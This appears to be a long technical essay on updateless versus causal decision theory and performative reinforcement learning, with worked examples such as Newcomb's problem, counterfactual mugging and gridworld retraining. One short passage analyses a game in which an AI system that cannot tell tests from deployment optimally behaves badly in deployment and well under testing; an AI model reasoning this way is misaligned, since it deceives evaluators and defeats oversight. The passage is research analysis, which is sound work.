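The best plan also satisfies a driver who reconsiders one choice at a time. This follows from a result that Jessica Taylor proved for a broad class of problems in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. UDT is updateless decision theory, and CDT is causal decision theory. In a memoryless environment, the agent chooses from its current observation alone, and different states can look the same. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is a rule for beliefs about one's own place in the world. In Taylor's version, the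 agent weights each state that could produce its current observation by how often it expects to visit that state, as the driver did above.

According to the theorem, an optimal policy uses only actions that a causal reasoner with these beliefs would rate best, given that the policy governs all other choices. An updateless agent follows an optimal policy, so a causal reasoner who checks that policy one choice at a time will have no reason to change it.

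To see why, take any policy and, after one observation, shift a small probability δ from action b to action a. Each visit to that observation now goes differently with probability δ. J changes by δ times the expected number of visits times the value of a minus the value of b, plus terms of order δ² and higher from runs where two or more visits go differently. These extra terms hardly matter when δ is small. So if the policy uses an action b that is worse than a, a small shift raises J, which means the policy wasn't optimal. In the driver's case, moving from p = 2/3 to 2/3 + δ changes J by exactly −3δ², with no term proportional to δ.

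Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the same result for finite decision problems, as a commenter on Taylor's post noted. Taylor connected the result to updateless reasoning and to reinforcement learning notation.

### Why the converse fails

A policy can be suboptimal even if the causal reasoner would not change it. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, always continuing earns 2 and always exiting earns 1. But a driver who always exits sees no reason to change, because continuing just once would lead to the second exit and a payoff of 0. To do better, the driver would have to change both choices together, as in the coordination game against a copy. The expected payoff J = 1 − p + 2p² falls until p = 1/4 and then rises, so a policy gradient that starts below 1/4 ends up always exiting.

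Evidential decision theory does better in this example. An evidential reasoner treats the present choice as evidence about every other choice made after the same observation, so it considers changing all of them at once. When there is only one observation, this amounts to comparing whole policies, provided the reasoner doesn't count two-exit trips twice. With several observations, it can still settle on a policy that isn't the best. In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, the player first chooses among L, C and R. After L, the player faces the same choice again and can't distinguish it from the first. The sequence L, R, X has a payoff of 5, the sequence R, Y has a payoff of 1, and every other sequence has a payoff of 0. The best policy chooses L and R with equal probability, then plays X, for an expected payoff of 5/4. A player who always plays R and then Y gets 1, and can't improve by changing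 the choice after either observation alone.

The same game has a worse fixed point for causal reasoning. A player who always picks C, and would play X if that choice arose, earns nothing. No single change helps, because the prize of 5 requires both an L and an R. The gradient is zero there, although playing both L and R with small probability would raise J. Tewolde and colleagues show that the fixed points of causal reasoning are exactly the points where the first-order conditions for a maximum of J hold. They also show that finding an optimal policy in such games is NP-hard, so no efficient method will always find one unless P = NP. Fixed points, however, always exist. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends that guarantee to games with several forgetful players, where a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

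In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared gradient methods and related algorithms on 61 problems, with gradients calculated from the full decision tree. On the problems they highlight that were small enough for a commercial solver to find the true optimum, the other methods found it too. They did less well on larger problems. On one random problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, the solver's unfinished search had reached 0.69, while plain gradient descent stopped at 0.55 and the best of the other methods at 0.65.

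Some of their problems concern an AI system that can't tell a test from deployment. In a small example, the system gets 10 for bad behaviour in deployment and 1 for good behaviour, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5, and at most two tests. If the second test also comes with probability 4/5, a system that behaves well with probability g earns

J = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

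The system's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns 2.43. Always behaving badly earns 2 and is also a fixed point. A gradient learner that starts with g below about 0.02 will end up there.

### Treating the forecast as one's own action

Taylor's theorem also covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the player, because the copy's choice is then one more visit to the same observation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* develops this idea. A player who sees the boxes assigns equal probability to being the original and being the copy. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, taking one box gains 10 if the player is the copy, because the predictor then fills the box, and loses 5 if the player is the original. The average gain is 2.5 per decision, or 5 per game with two decisions, which is the true slope of J. REINFORCE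 also gives 5 if it credits the predictor's draw.

The approach can also handle predictors that do more than run one copy of the agent. In one example from the paper, a twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ when the agent cooperates with probability p, as it would if it ran three copies of the agent and followed the majority with probability 5/6. For any response that varies smoothly with the policy, the paper constructs beliefs about one's own location that make the optimal policy acceptable to a causal reasoner. If the response is discontinuous, in some cases no reasonable beliefs do this.

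### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, adds an observation that the agent would do better to ignore. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this and has just seen heads.

Let p be the probability that the agent pays when asked, and suppose the predictor awards the prize with the same probability. Then

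J = ½ × (−100p) + ½ × 10,000p = 4,950p.

An agent pays if it chooses its policy before the coin toss. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs the agent 100. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse then, although both would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. An updateless agent still pays because it gives both sides of the coin the same weight after the toss as before. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that such an agent can "win more cookies overall" by agreeing to pay.

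The ordinary gradient is −50, because paying costs 100 in half of all runs. The response term is +5,000, because the prize is worth 10,000 in the other half. At p = 0.5, REINFORCE samples the following runs with equal probability.

| Coin | What happens | Payoff | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | agent pays | −100 | −50 |
| heads | agent refuses | 0 | 0 |
| tails | agent gets the prize | 10,000 | 0 |
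| tails | agent gets nothing | 0 | 0 |

REINFORCE's gradient estimates average −12.5, while the true slope with respect to θ is +1,237.5. The prize doesn't contribute to the estimates because the agent takes no action on tails, so there is no log-probability for the payoff to multiply. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, for the same reason. REINFORCE therefore learns to refuse, and its average payoff falls from 2,475 towards 0. An agent that learns a table of action values also refuses, because it learns a value of −100 for paying and 0 for refusing.

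If the predictor decides on the prize by asking a copy of the agent for 100, the training software can log the copy's answer and credit it with the 10,000. At p = 0.5, a tails run in which the copy agrees then pushes θ up by 5,000. The four possible pushes average +1,237.5, which matches the gradient of expected reward. A causal reasoner who thinks it might be the copy also pays, since the request is equally likely to come from the real predictor after heads or from the simulation after tails.

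Measuring the return of whole policies also works, and is easy here. Always refusing earns 0, and always paying earns more on average as long as more than one toss in 101 lands tails. But the measurement has to include the tails runs. If recording starts only when the predictor asks for money, the measured return is −100p, and even an evolutionary search will learn to refuse. Where each run starts is usually a practical detail. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learners match rewards to actions, points out that REINFORCE in its standard form depends on dividing experience into episodes and assuming that rewards in one don't depend on actions in another. In the mugging, an episode that starts after the toss, when the predictor asks for money, leaves out the tails payoff that makes paying worthwhile.

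### When policy search makes the updateless choice

| Problem | Draws from the policy | Ordinary slope | Response term | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver | choices at both exits | 4 − 6p | 0 | 4 − 6p |
| Newcomb's problem | player's choice and forecast | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | choice after heads and forecast after tails | −50 | +5,000 | +4,950 |

Policy search makes the updateless choice if it credits or measures every use of the policy that affects the reward, its runs start before the agent has observed anything, and it finds the global maximum of J. It can miss that maximum, as in the absent-minded driver problem with payoffs 1, 0 and 2.

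The original driver problem doesn't tell us much about whether a learner is updateless, since REINFORCE solves it while crediting only the agent's own actions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015) that a problem can distinguish an updateless or evidential agent from a causal one only if the choice of policy carries information beyond the effects of the agent following it. Counterfactual mugging meets this requirement.

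### From choosing outputs to choosing policies

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai described the decision algorithm of an AI that has its own source code and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent picked the best output for the X it received, without using X to rule out any possible worlds.

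This can fail when copies with different inputs have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and the other sees 2, and they win a prize only if they choose different letters. An agent that considers one input at a time has no reason to prefer either letter, so both copies may pick the same one. Dai's later version chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) describes an agent that calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping, keeps the best one, and looks up the output for whatever input it receives. Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection.

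A reasoner can also consider whole policies without being updateless. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter found that evidential decision theory has two versions when an agent acts repeatedly. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the environment, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole future policy as evidence. Both also take account of what they have already observed, so once the coin has landed heads, they expect to lose 100 by paying and they refuse.

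Dai's procedure assumes that the agent can calculate the utility of every mapping in advance, which no real agent can do. More computing time can also cause a problem. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin toss. An agent that thinks long enough can work out the digit, and then it knows that the tails case was never possible. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) suggests choosing the policy early, before the agent has had time to work out such facts. The agent runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent uses its beliefs after a short run to choose a policy for how to use its beliefs from the full run. This agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to compute in the short run.

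Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how short the first run should be. If the run is too long, the agent already knows the digit, and if it is too short, the agent's beliefs are too poor to choose a sensible policy. Years later, Martín Soto argued that this problem has no general solution, because not knowing the digit and not knowing enough to choose well both come from having learned too little. An agent would have to know in advance which facts to ignore.

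### The optimiser and the agent it produces

A training process can select the updateless policy without producing an agent that reasons updatelessly. Suppose an evolutionary search in the mugging produces an agent that always pays. This agent may simply hand over 100 whenever asked, without any reasoning about the problem. If the prize then drops from 10,000 to 50, paying loses 25 per run on average. An agent that reasoned about the whole problem would stop paying at once, but one that pays by habit would continue until the search was run again.

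One reply is that this matters less if training covers many different stakes. The best policy then pays exactly when the prize is larger than the cost, and an agent that gets this right for stakes it has never seen must be comparing the two somehow. But the agent needn't be updateless to do this, because a causal reasoner who thinks it might be the predictor's copy pays under the same conditions. The same problem arises wherever Taylor's theorem applies, since an updateless agent and a suitable causal reasoner can then follow the same optimal policy. Some problems do separate them. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a causal reasoner who is used to exiting will keep exiting, while an updateless one will switch to continuing. A language model's written reasoning may offer further evidence.

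Selection can produce agents that learn differently from the process that selected them. *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives evolution as an example. Evolution compares whole genomes by how well they reproduce, but an animal can't learn from that signal during its life, since it would have to die to receive it. It needs some other way to judge its actions, such as predicting their value. Krueger and colleagues' evolutionary loop around a short-sighted learner had the same structure.

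Philosophers also dispute whether earning more shows that a choice is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the player can see that taking both boxes will bring $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz considers taking both the rational choice, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A training process that maximises J applies this standard by construction. Schwarz could accept every calculation above and still say that such a process trains agents to choose irrationally because doing so earns more.

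## A gridworld that reacts: retraining until the policy is stable

The problems so far come mostly from philosophy and game theory, but machine-learning researchers reached the same difficulty through forecasting, where a prediction can change the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely. In a simplified version of the paper's coin example, a forecaster predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin partly follows the forecast, with a true probability of 0.7 + 0.2θ. If the forecaster starts at θ = 0 and keeps refitting θ to fresh tosses, it moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the forecast and the frequency of heads are both 75%, and the forecast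 is performatively stable because refitting no longer changes it. However, a forecast of 83% has the smallest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

### Who reacts to whom

Mandal and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning and tested it in a gridworld, a small map on which an actor moves one cell at a time from a start to a goal. Several agents share control of the actor. The principal, which does the learning, picks a direction. Each follower either accepts it or proposes another, and the majority of followers decides. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a slightly worse one and 0.5 for a dangerous one. A follower receives an extra penalty of 0.05 whenever it intervenes.

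The followers react to the principal's whole policy. Each follower has its own randomly altered copy of the map and computes the value of each action given that policy. The simulation averages these values across the followers and applies a softmax to get a joint policy. The followers are part of the principal's environment, so the same choice of "up" can lead to different cells depending on how the principal steers elsewhere.

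The softmax temperature controls how abruptly the followers react. If one option is worth 0.05 more than another, followers choose it with odds of 1.6 to 1 at a temperature of 0.1, but 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 0.005. At the lower temperature, a small change in the principal's policy can move followers from almost never intervening to almost always intervening.

### Deploy, observe, solve, redeploy

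The principal starts with a policy that would be nearly optimal if nobody intervened. It then repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy π.
2. Observe M(π), the environment that results once the followers have responded.
3. Find the policy π′ that does best in M(π), as if M(π) were going to stay as it is.
4. Deploy π′, which becomes the new π.

This is repeated retraining, which the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes as the standard way to deal with data that shift over time.

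Step 3 maximises V(π′; π) over π′ while π stays fixed. At π′ = π, the gradient of V(π′; π) with respect to π′ is the ordinary policy gradient. So retraining increases the same objective as REINFORCE, but maximises it fully before the environment can respond. The followers' response to the new policy changes the environment in the next round, but the procedure does not account for the principal's own choice having caused that change. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the suboptimal results of earlier retraining methods to this step, which treats the dynamics as fixed.

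Mandal and colleagues also tried taking one gradient step per round instead of solving the whole problem. This version accounts for the current rewards but not for how they change with the policy, so it also leaves out the response term.

### What the regulariser does

Retraining may never reach a stable policy. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, the best reply is to always go to Aleppo if the traveller's probability a of going there is below 2/3, and to always go to Damascus if it is above 2/3. The traveller therefore ends up switching cities every round and earns 5 and 0 in turn.

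The trouble is that a small change in a near 2/3 moves the solution from one extreme to the other. Mandal and colleagues smooth out this jump with a regulariser, a penalty that they subtract from the return in step 3. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted as usual. The expected return is then the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a), and step 3 maximises

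Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)².

The penalty is smallest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, and λ sets its weight. In a one-shot problem, d is just the list of action probabilities. For the traveller, the solution of step 3 is

new a = 1/2 + (10 − 15a)/(2λ),

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond them. Changing a by some amount changes the next a by 7.5/λ times as much, in the opposite direction. The process therefore converges if λ is above 7.5.

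| Round | a with λ = 5 | a with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.56 |
| later | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | settles at 0.57 |

The penalty also changes the result. With λ = 10, the traveller settles at 0.57 instead of 2/3 and earns 6.53 instead of 6.67. A larger λ moves the policy closer to an even split.

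For the general case, Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment reacts gradually. If two policies have visit counts d and d′, their rewards and transition probabilities must satisfy

‖r − r′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P − P′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖,

where the double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers. Their Theorem 1 says that retraining converges to the stable solution of the regularised problem if

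λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states. Convergence is fast. If λ is twice this threshold and γ is 0.9, about 30 rounds bring the visit counts within 0.01 of their final values.

Perdomo and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for predictions, which requires a loss function that curves upwards strongly enough to outweigh the reaction of the data. Expected return is linear in d, so the regulariser has to supply the curvature.

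The threshold in Theorem 1 is sufficient but far from necessary. For the traveller it is about 190, although 7.5 is enough. With γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 10,000. Mandal and colleagues also bound how much less return the regularised solution earns than the performatively optimal policy. This bound shrinks to zero as the environment's reaction shrinks to zero.

### What happened in the gridworld

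In the experiments, γ was 0.9 and each run lasted 1,000 rounds. With λ = 1, retraining converged if the followers reacted smoothly, but not at a temperature of 0.005. At a temperature of 0.1, it converged only if λ was large enough, and a larger λ made it converge faster. The version with one gradient step per round converged with small steps and diverged with large ones. It converged fastest when the step size was close to 1/λ.

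In these tests the principal could observe the followers' policy directly. Mandal and colleagues also had the principal learn about the environment from sampled runs of up to 100 steps each. Its policy then ended up near the stable policy instead of exactly on it, and came closer with more runs per round.

The plots show how far the policy moves from one round to the next. For the gradient version, they also show how far the policy falls short of the best one for the current environment. Neither measure compares the deployed policy's return with the highest return any deployed policy could achieve, so the experiment shows when retraining settles but not whether it settles on a good policy.

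### Stable policies are ratifiable

If a policy takes an inferior action in a state it visits, correcting that action would raise its return if the environment stayed the same, so the policy isn't stable. A stable policy is therefore ratifiable in every state it visits. As we saw, a policy that is ratifiable in every state, including those it doesn't visit, is stable.

A policy can meet one of the two conditions without the other only because of states it never visits. Suppose an agent can leave a room for a reward of 1, or go on to a second room, where action a gives 0 and action b gives 2. A policy that leaves at once but would choose a in the second room is ratifiable in the only room it visits, because going on and then choosing a would give 0, but it isn't stable, because going on and choosing b would give 2. Apart from such cases, retraining without a regulariser can stop only where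 a value learner can converge.

The match holds in Newcomb's problem. In step 3, taking both boxes is always worth more than taking one, so the first round of retraining sets the player's probability p of one-boxing to 0, and it stays there in later rounds.

With the regulariser, the new p is 1/2 − 5/(2λ) for any λ above 5. At λ = 10 the player takes one box a quarter of the time and earns 6.25. This is more than the two-boxer's 5, but only because the penalty pulls p towards 1/2, and no λ can raise it above that. Theorem 1 would require a λ of at least 240 here. At λ = 240, p is about 0.49, so the payoffs have little effect on the player's choice.

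### Slower and larger environments

People usually take time to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the policy. In the paper's gridworld, a single follower mixes its old policy with a fresh response, which gets weight w. With w = 0.15, about 61% of the follower's behaviour still comes from its old policy after three rounds. A principal that retrains after every round is therefore mostly reacting to behaviour shaped by policies it has already replaced.

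One remedy is to keep each policy for k rounds and retrain only on data from the last round. Rank and colleagues propose a variant that also uses data from the earlier rounds but gives it less weight. With k = 3 and their usual setting, the three rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. This variant settled fastest at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.15. Waiting gives the principal better data on how the follower responds to the current policy, but step 3 still treats that response as fixed, so the target remains a stable policy.

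*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) deals with environments that have too many states for a table. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in D features of each state and action, so the amount of data needed depends on D instead of the number of states. In the special case of a table, its proof requires a smaller λ than the earlier proof, by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³. But it also requires that the transitions not react too strongly to the policy, and a larger λ can't compensate if they do.

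### Mixtures of policies

All these guarantees need an environment that reacts gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools, which often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can greatly change a student's prospects. With jumps like this, a stable model may not exist. Even when the data react gradually, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable if the reaction is strong.

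Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner deploy a mixture. The learner draws one model at random from a list, and the environment reacts to that model. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on average in the environments the listed models produced.

A mixture of policies can earn less than a single policy that randomises. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, a traveller whose policy is to toss a coin earns 6.25 on average. If the traveller instead draws "always Aleppo" or "always Damascus" with equal chances and Death responds to the policy drawn, the average is 2.5.

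Running a no-regret algorithm and listing every model it deploys produces a stable mixture. An algorithm has no regret if its average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight goes to zero. Regret and stability both compare the learner with an alternative on the data that the learner's own choices produced, so the result holds for any environment, however abruptly it reacts.

In Newcomb's problem, a player's average regret is 5 times its average probability p of taking one box, because each time it took one box, taking both would have earned it 5 more. A player who always takes one box therefore has the highest possible regret, even though it also earns the most.

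### Local and global stability

Mandal asks whether mixtures work equally well in reinforcement learning, where the policy can also change the transitions between states. The answer depends on the kind of stability. The global gap of a mixture is the most that any single policy π′ could gain on average if each environment stayed as it is:

max over π′ of E[ V(π′; π) − V(π; π) ],

where the average is over policies π drawn from the mixture. The local gap replaces this gain with a first-order estimate from the action values, with each state weighted, as before, by how often the deployed policy visits it. In the example with two rooms, the policy that leaves at once has a local gap of zero but a positive global gap, because it gives the second room no weight.

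Mandal proves that a simple algorithm drives the local gap to zero in any environment. The algorithm, a form of Hedge, starts with equal probabilities for all actions. After each deployment it multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η w(s) q(s, a)) and rescales, where w(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s and η is a step size. The mixture consists of all the policies deployed along the way. After T deployments, its local gap is at most

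√(S ln A / (2T)) / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions. Halving the bound takes four times as many deployments. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, and getting the bound down to 1 takes about 69,000 deployments. The mixture then contains 69,000 policies, and Mandal lists finding smaller mixtures as an open problem. The updates use q, so they leave out the response term, and in Newcomb's problem the algorithm learns to take both boxes.

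The global gap can't always be closed. In a small case of Mandal's counterexample, the survival chain, an agent must pass through two rooms, each with a left and a right door. In version A of the building, the left doors are safe and the right doors are deadly, and version B swaps them. An agent that gets through both rooms earns a reward of 1 per step from then on. The environment always responds with the version in which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

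The best policy tosses a fair coin at each door and survives a quarter of the time. We can mix two policies close to it, one that leans slightly left and one that leans slightly right. The left-leaning policy faces version B and the right-leaning one faces version A. In either room, each door is safe in one version and deadly in the other, so the first-order estimate of the possible gain is almost zero. The local gap shrinks to zero as both policies approach a fair coin.

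A policy that goes left in both rooms would always survive version A and never survive version B. Its survival rate would be one half, twice that of the policies in the mixture. The gain comes from changing both choices together, so a first-order test doesn't detect it. The same happens in the absent-minded driver problem with payoffs 1, 0 and 2. Mandal proves that every mixture in this example has a global gap.

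But the agent can't collect this gain. If it deployed the policy of always going left, the environment would respond with version B and the agent would never survive. An updateless agent would keep tossing its coins, so a global gap doesn't necessarily mean a better policy is available.

### How small the global gap can get

Mandal can limit the global gap if the transitions don't react much. The condition is that, for every deployed policy, the transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference. They may jump around within that range, and the rewards may react without any limit. Hedge without the weights w(s) then reduces the global gap at the same 1/√T rate, down to a floor of at most

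γ ε_P / (1 − γ)³.

With γ = 0.9 this is 900 ε_P. Since returns can't exceed 10, the guarantee is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.011.

A second result gives a lower bound on the global gap for learners that see only sampled runs of the policies they have deployed. In Mandal's example, an agent chooses once among K actions, and all but one hidden action succeed half the time. The hidden action succeeds slightly more often than that if the agent plays it less than half the time, and slightly less often otherwise. If K is at least 20 and the learner has at most K/(24 ε_P²) runs, then for some choice of the hidden action its expected global gap is at least γ ε_P / (8(1 − γ)). With 20 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, an algorithm needs at least about 8,300 runs to guarantee an expected gap below about 0.011 whichever action is hidden.

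Mandal calls this floor unavoidable, which is too strong, because the theorem covers only learners with a limited number of runs. A learner with enough runs could identify the hidden action and alternate between two policies, one that plays it exactly half the time and one that plays it slightly less. The action's advantage and disadvantage would then cancel, and the gap would shrink to almost zero. The survival chain gives a floor that no amount of data can remove, but that floor is proportional to ε_P², so it is much lower when ε_P is small. Mandal used an AI model, Claude Fable 5, to generate both counterexamples.

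### When stability is worth having

When a policy is stable, its operator can collect new data, refit and get the same policy back, which ends what Perdomo and colleagues call the cat-and-mouse game of retraining. Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Data from the current deployment are enough to check it if they cover the relevant actions, but optimality also depends on how the environment would react to policies that nobody has deployed.

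Small retraining steps also avoid sudden changes for the people affected, while a search for the optimum may have to try very different policies on them. An optimal policy may get more reward by making people easier to predict, like the forecaster who announces 83% to influence the coin. A designer who shares Krueger and colleagues' worry about recommendation systems may prefer the stable forecast of 75%, because it is accurate.

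But a forecast may be accurate because it caused the outcome it predicted, as with the bank. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models to people whose opinions are confirmed by a like-minded community. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable models are close to optimal ones if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is steeply curved. Miller and colleagues show that the bound on this distance can be too loose to be informative, and that a stable model can even be the worst one available.

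In a numerical version of their example, a model θ between −10 and 10 has the loss θ²/2 − θz, and deploying it shifts the data to z = 0.75θ. At θ = 4, z is 3 and the loss is −4. Retraining on these data moves θ to 3, which would lower the loss to −4.5 if z stayed at 3. But z falls to 2.25, and the loss rises to −2.25. The loss keeps rising with each round of retraining as θ approaches 0, where the loss is 0, the highest any model can have once the data have shifted. The best models, at θ = 10 and θ = −10, have a loss of −25.

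Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors behaves the same way. With λ above about 10.5, retraining converges to the even mix, which loses 3 a round and is the worst policy in the game. If the agent starts with rock and uses no regulariser, it cycles through paper, scissors and rock forever, and draws every round once the opponent has adapted.

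## A gridworld that reacts: gradients that include the reaction

Retraining ignores the response term, so at best it finds a stable policy, and small gradient steps that ignore the term do no better. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) studied several learners who each follow their own ordinary gradient in an environment that reacts to all of them. The learners end up near a stable equilibrium, with an error that depends on how strongly the environment reacts.

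Two algorithms aim at the performatively optimal policy instead. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), Chen and Huang measure the full gradient by deploying slightly different policies. Two months later, Basu and colleagues introduced Performative Policy Gradient (PePG), which calculates the response term from a model of the environment's reaction. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

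### Putting the missing terms back

The standard derivation of the policy gradient drops every term except the policy's own. To keep the others, let the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a; θ) and the reward r(s, a; θ) depend on the policy's parameters θ. The expected return is the sum of P(τ) R(τ) over all runs τ. Both factors now change with θ, so the product rule gives

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ] + E[ ∇R(τ) ].

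As before, log P(τ) splits into a sum of policy terms and transition terms, and rewards that came before an action or a transition contribute nothing to its average. Write Gₜ for the discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards. Then

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) + γ Gₜ₊₁ ∇log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; θ) + ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ) ].

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second credits the policy for making good transitions more likely, and the third credits it for raising the rewards. The last two together make up the response term.

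Basu and colleagues state the theorem with the advantage, A(s, a), in place of both returns. The advantage is the action value minus the average value of the state. This substitution is standard in the first term, but it makes the second term average to zero, because the advantage doesn't depend on which state comes next and ∇log P averages to zero over the possible next states. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it estimates the advantage from the return that actually followed, which does depend on the next state.

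### The theorem in Newcomb's problem

If we write the predictor's response into the reward, transitions contribute nothing to the response term, so it consists only of the reward term. The theorem gives the same split into −5 and +10 as before.

We can also treat the predictor's draw as a transition. The game starts in a waiting room with only one possible move, after which the opaque box is full with probability p. At p = 0.5, a full box is worth 12.5 to the player on average and an empty one 2.5. The log-probability of a full box has a slope of 0.5 with respect to θ, and that of an empty box has a slope of −0.5. The transition term is therefore

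½ × 12.5 × 0.5 − ½ × 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

Adding REINFORCE's −1.25 gives the correct gradient, +1.25. This is the same correction as crediting the predictor's draw. If the transition term were weighted by the advantage, it would be zero, because the waiting room has only one move and that move's advantage is zero. The player would then learn to take both boxes.

Basu and colleagues also prove a result for comparing two policies that may be far apart, which they call the performative performance difference lemma. It starts from the split

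J(π) − J(π′) = [ V(π; π′) − V(π′; π′) ] + [ V(π; π) − V(π; π′) ].

The first bracket is the gain from switching to π while the environment is still adapted to π′, and it is the only one that retraining accounts for. The second is the further gain from the environment adapting to π. For a player who switches from both boxes to one, the brackets are 0 − 5 = −5 and 10 − 0 = 10.

The lemma gives the second bracket in terms of the changes in rewards and transition probabilities, so this bracket is small if the environment reacts weakly. Small steps don't make it negligible relative to the first bracket, which also shrinks. If the player moves from p = 0.5 to 0.51, the first bracket is −0.05 and the second is +0.10.

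### A bank that changes its applicants

As an example, Basu and colleagues describe a bank that sees each applicant's credit score and is more likely to lend to those with higher scores. It earns money if the applicant repays and loses money otherwise. The share of applicants who get loans then shifts the average score μ in the population:

next μ = (1 − β)μ + β f(share who get loans),

where f is some bounded function. A bank that ignores the shift chooses the best cutoff for today's applicants. In the simulation, it earns a clearly different average reward from a bank that chooses the best cutoff for the population its own policy will produce. Basu and colleagues call β the strength of the reaction, but once μ stops changing, it equals f(share who get loans) for any β above zero. So β controls how fast the population changes and has no direct effect on where it ends up.

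A simpler bank example shows how the gradients can differ. Suppose all applicants look alike and the bank lends to a share g of them. Loans help people build capital, so the probability of repayment is 0.5 + 0.4g. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1.5 from a default, so its expected profit is g − 0.25 per loan and g(g − 0.25) per applicant.

At g = 0.2 the average loan loses 0.05, so the ordinary slope is −0.05. But lending more would also make the existing loans safer, which adds a response term of +0.2 and brings the full slope to +0.15. A bank starting here that follows the ordinary gradient stops lending and earns nothing, while one that follows the full gradient ends up lending to everyone and earns 0.75 per applicant. If the bank starts below g = 0.125, both gradients lead it to stop lending.

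### What PePG has to know

Unlike REINFORCE, PePG needs ∇log P and ∇r, and no single run reveals them, so someone has to supply a formula for how the environment depends on the policy. For their main analysis, Basu and colleagues assume that each pair of state and action has one parameter, θ(s, a), which controls three things:

- the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a));
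- the action leads to state s′ with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a) ψ(s′)), where ψ is a known number for each state;
- the reward is ξ θ(s, a), cut off at a maximum size R_max, where ξ is a known constant.

This reaction is odd because the agent could earn the maximum reward everywhere without behaving any differently. If it adds the same amount to all of its parameters in a state, its rewards go up, but it still takes each action with the same probability. The predictors and drivers in the earlier examples respond to what the agent tends to do, so they wouldn't reward such a change.

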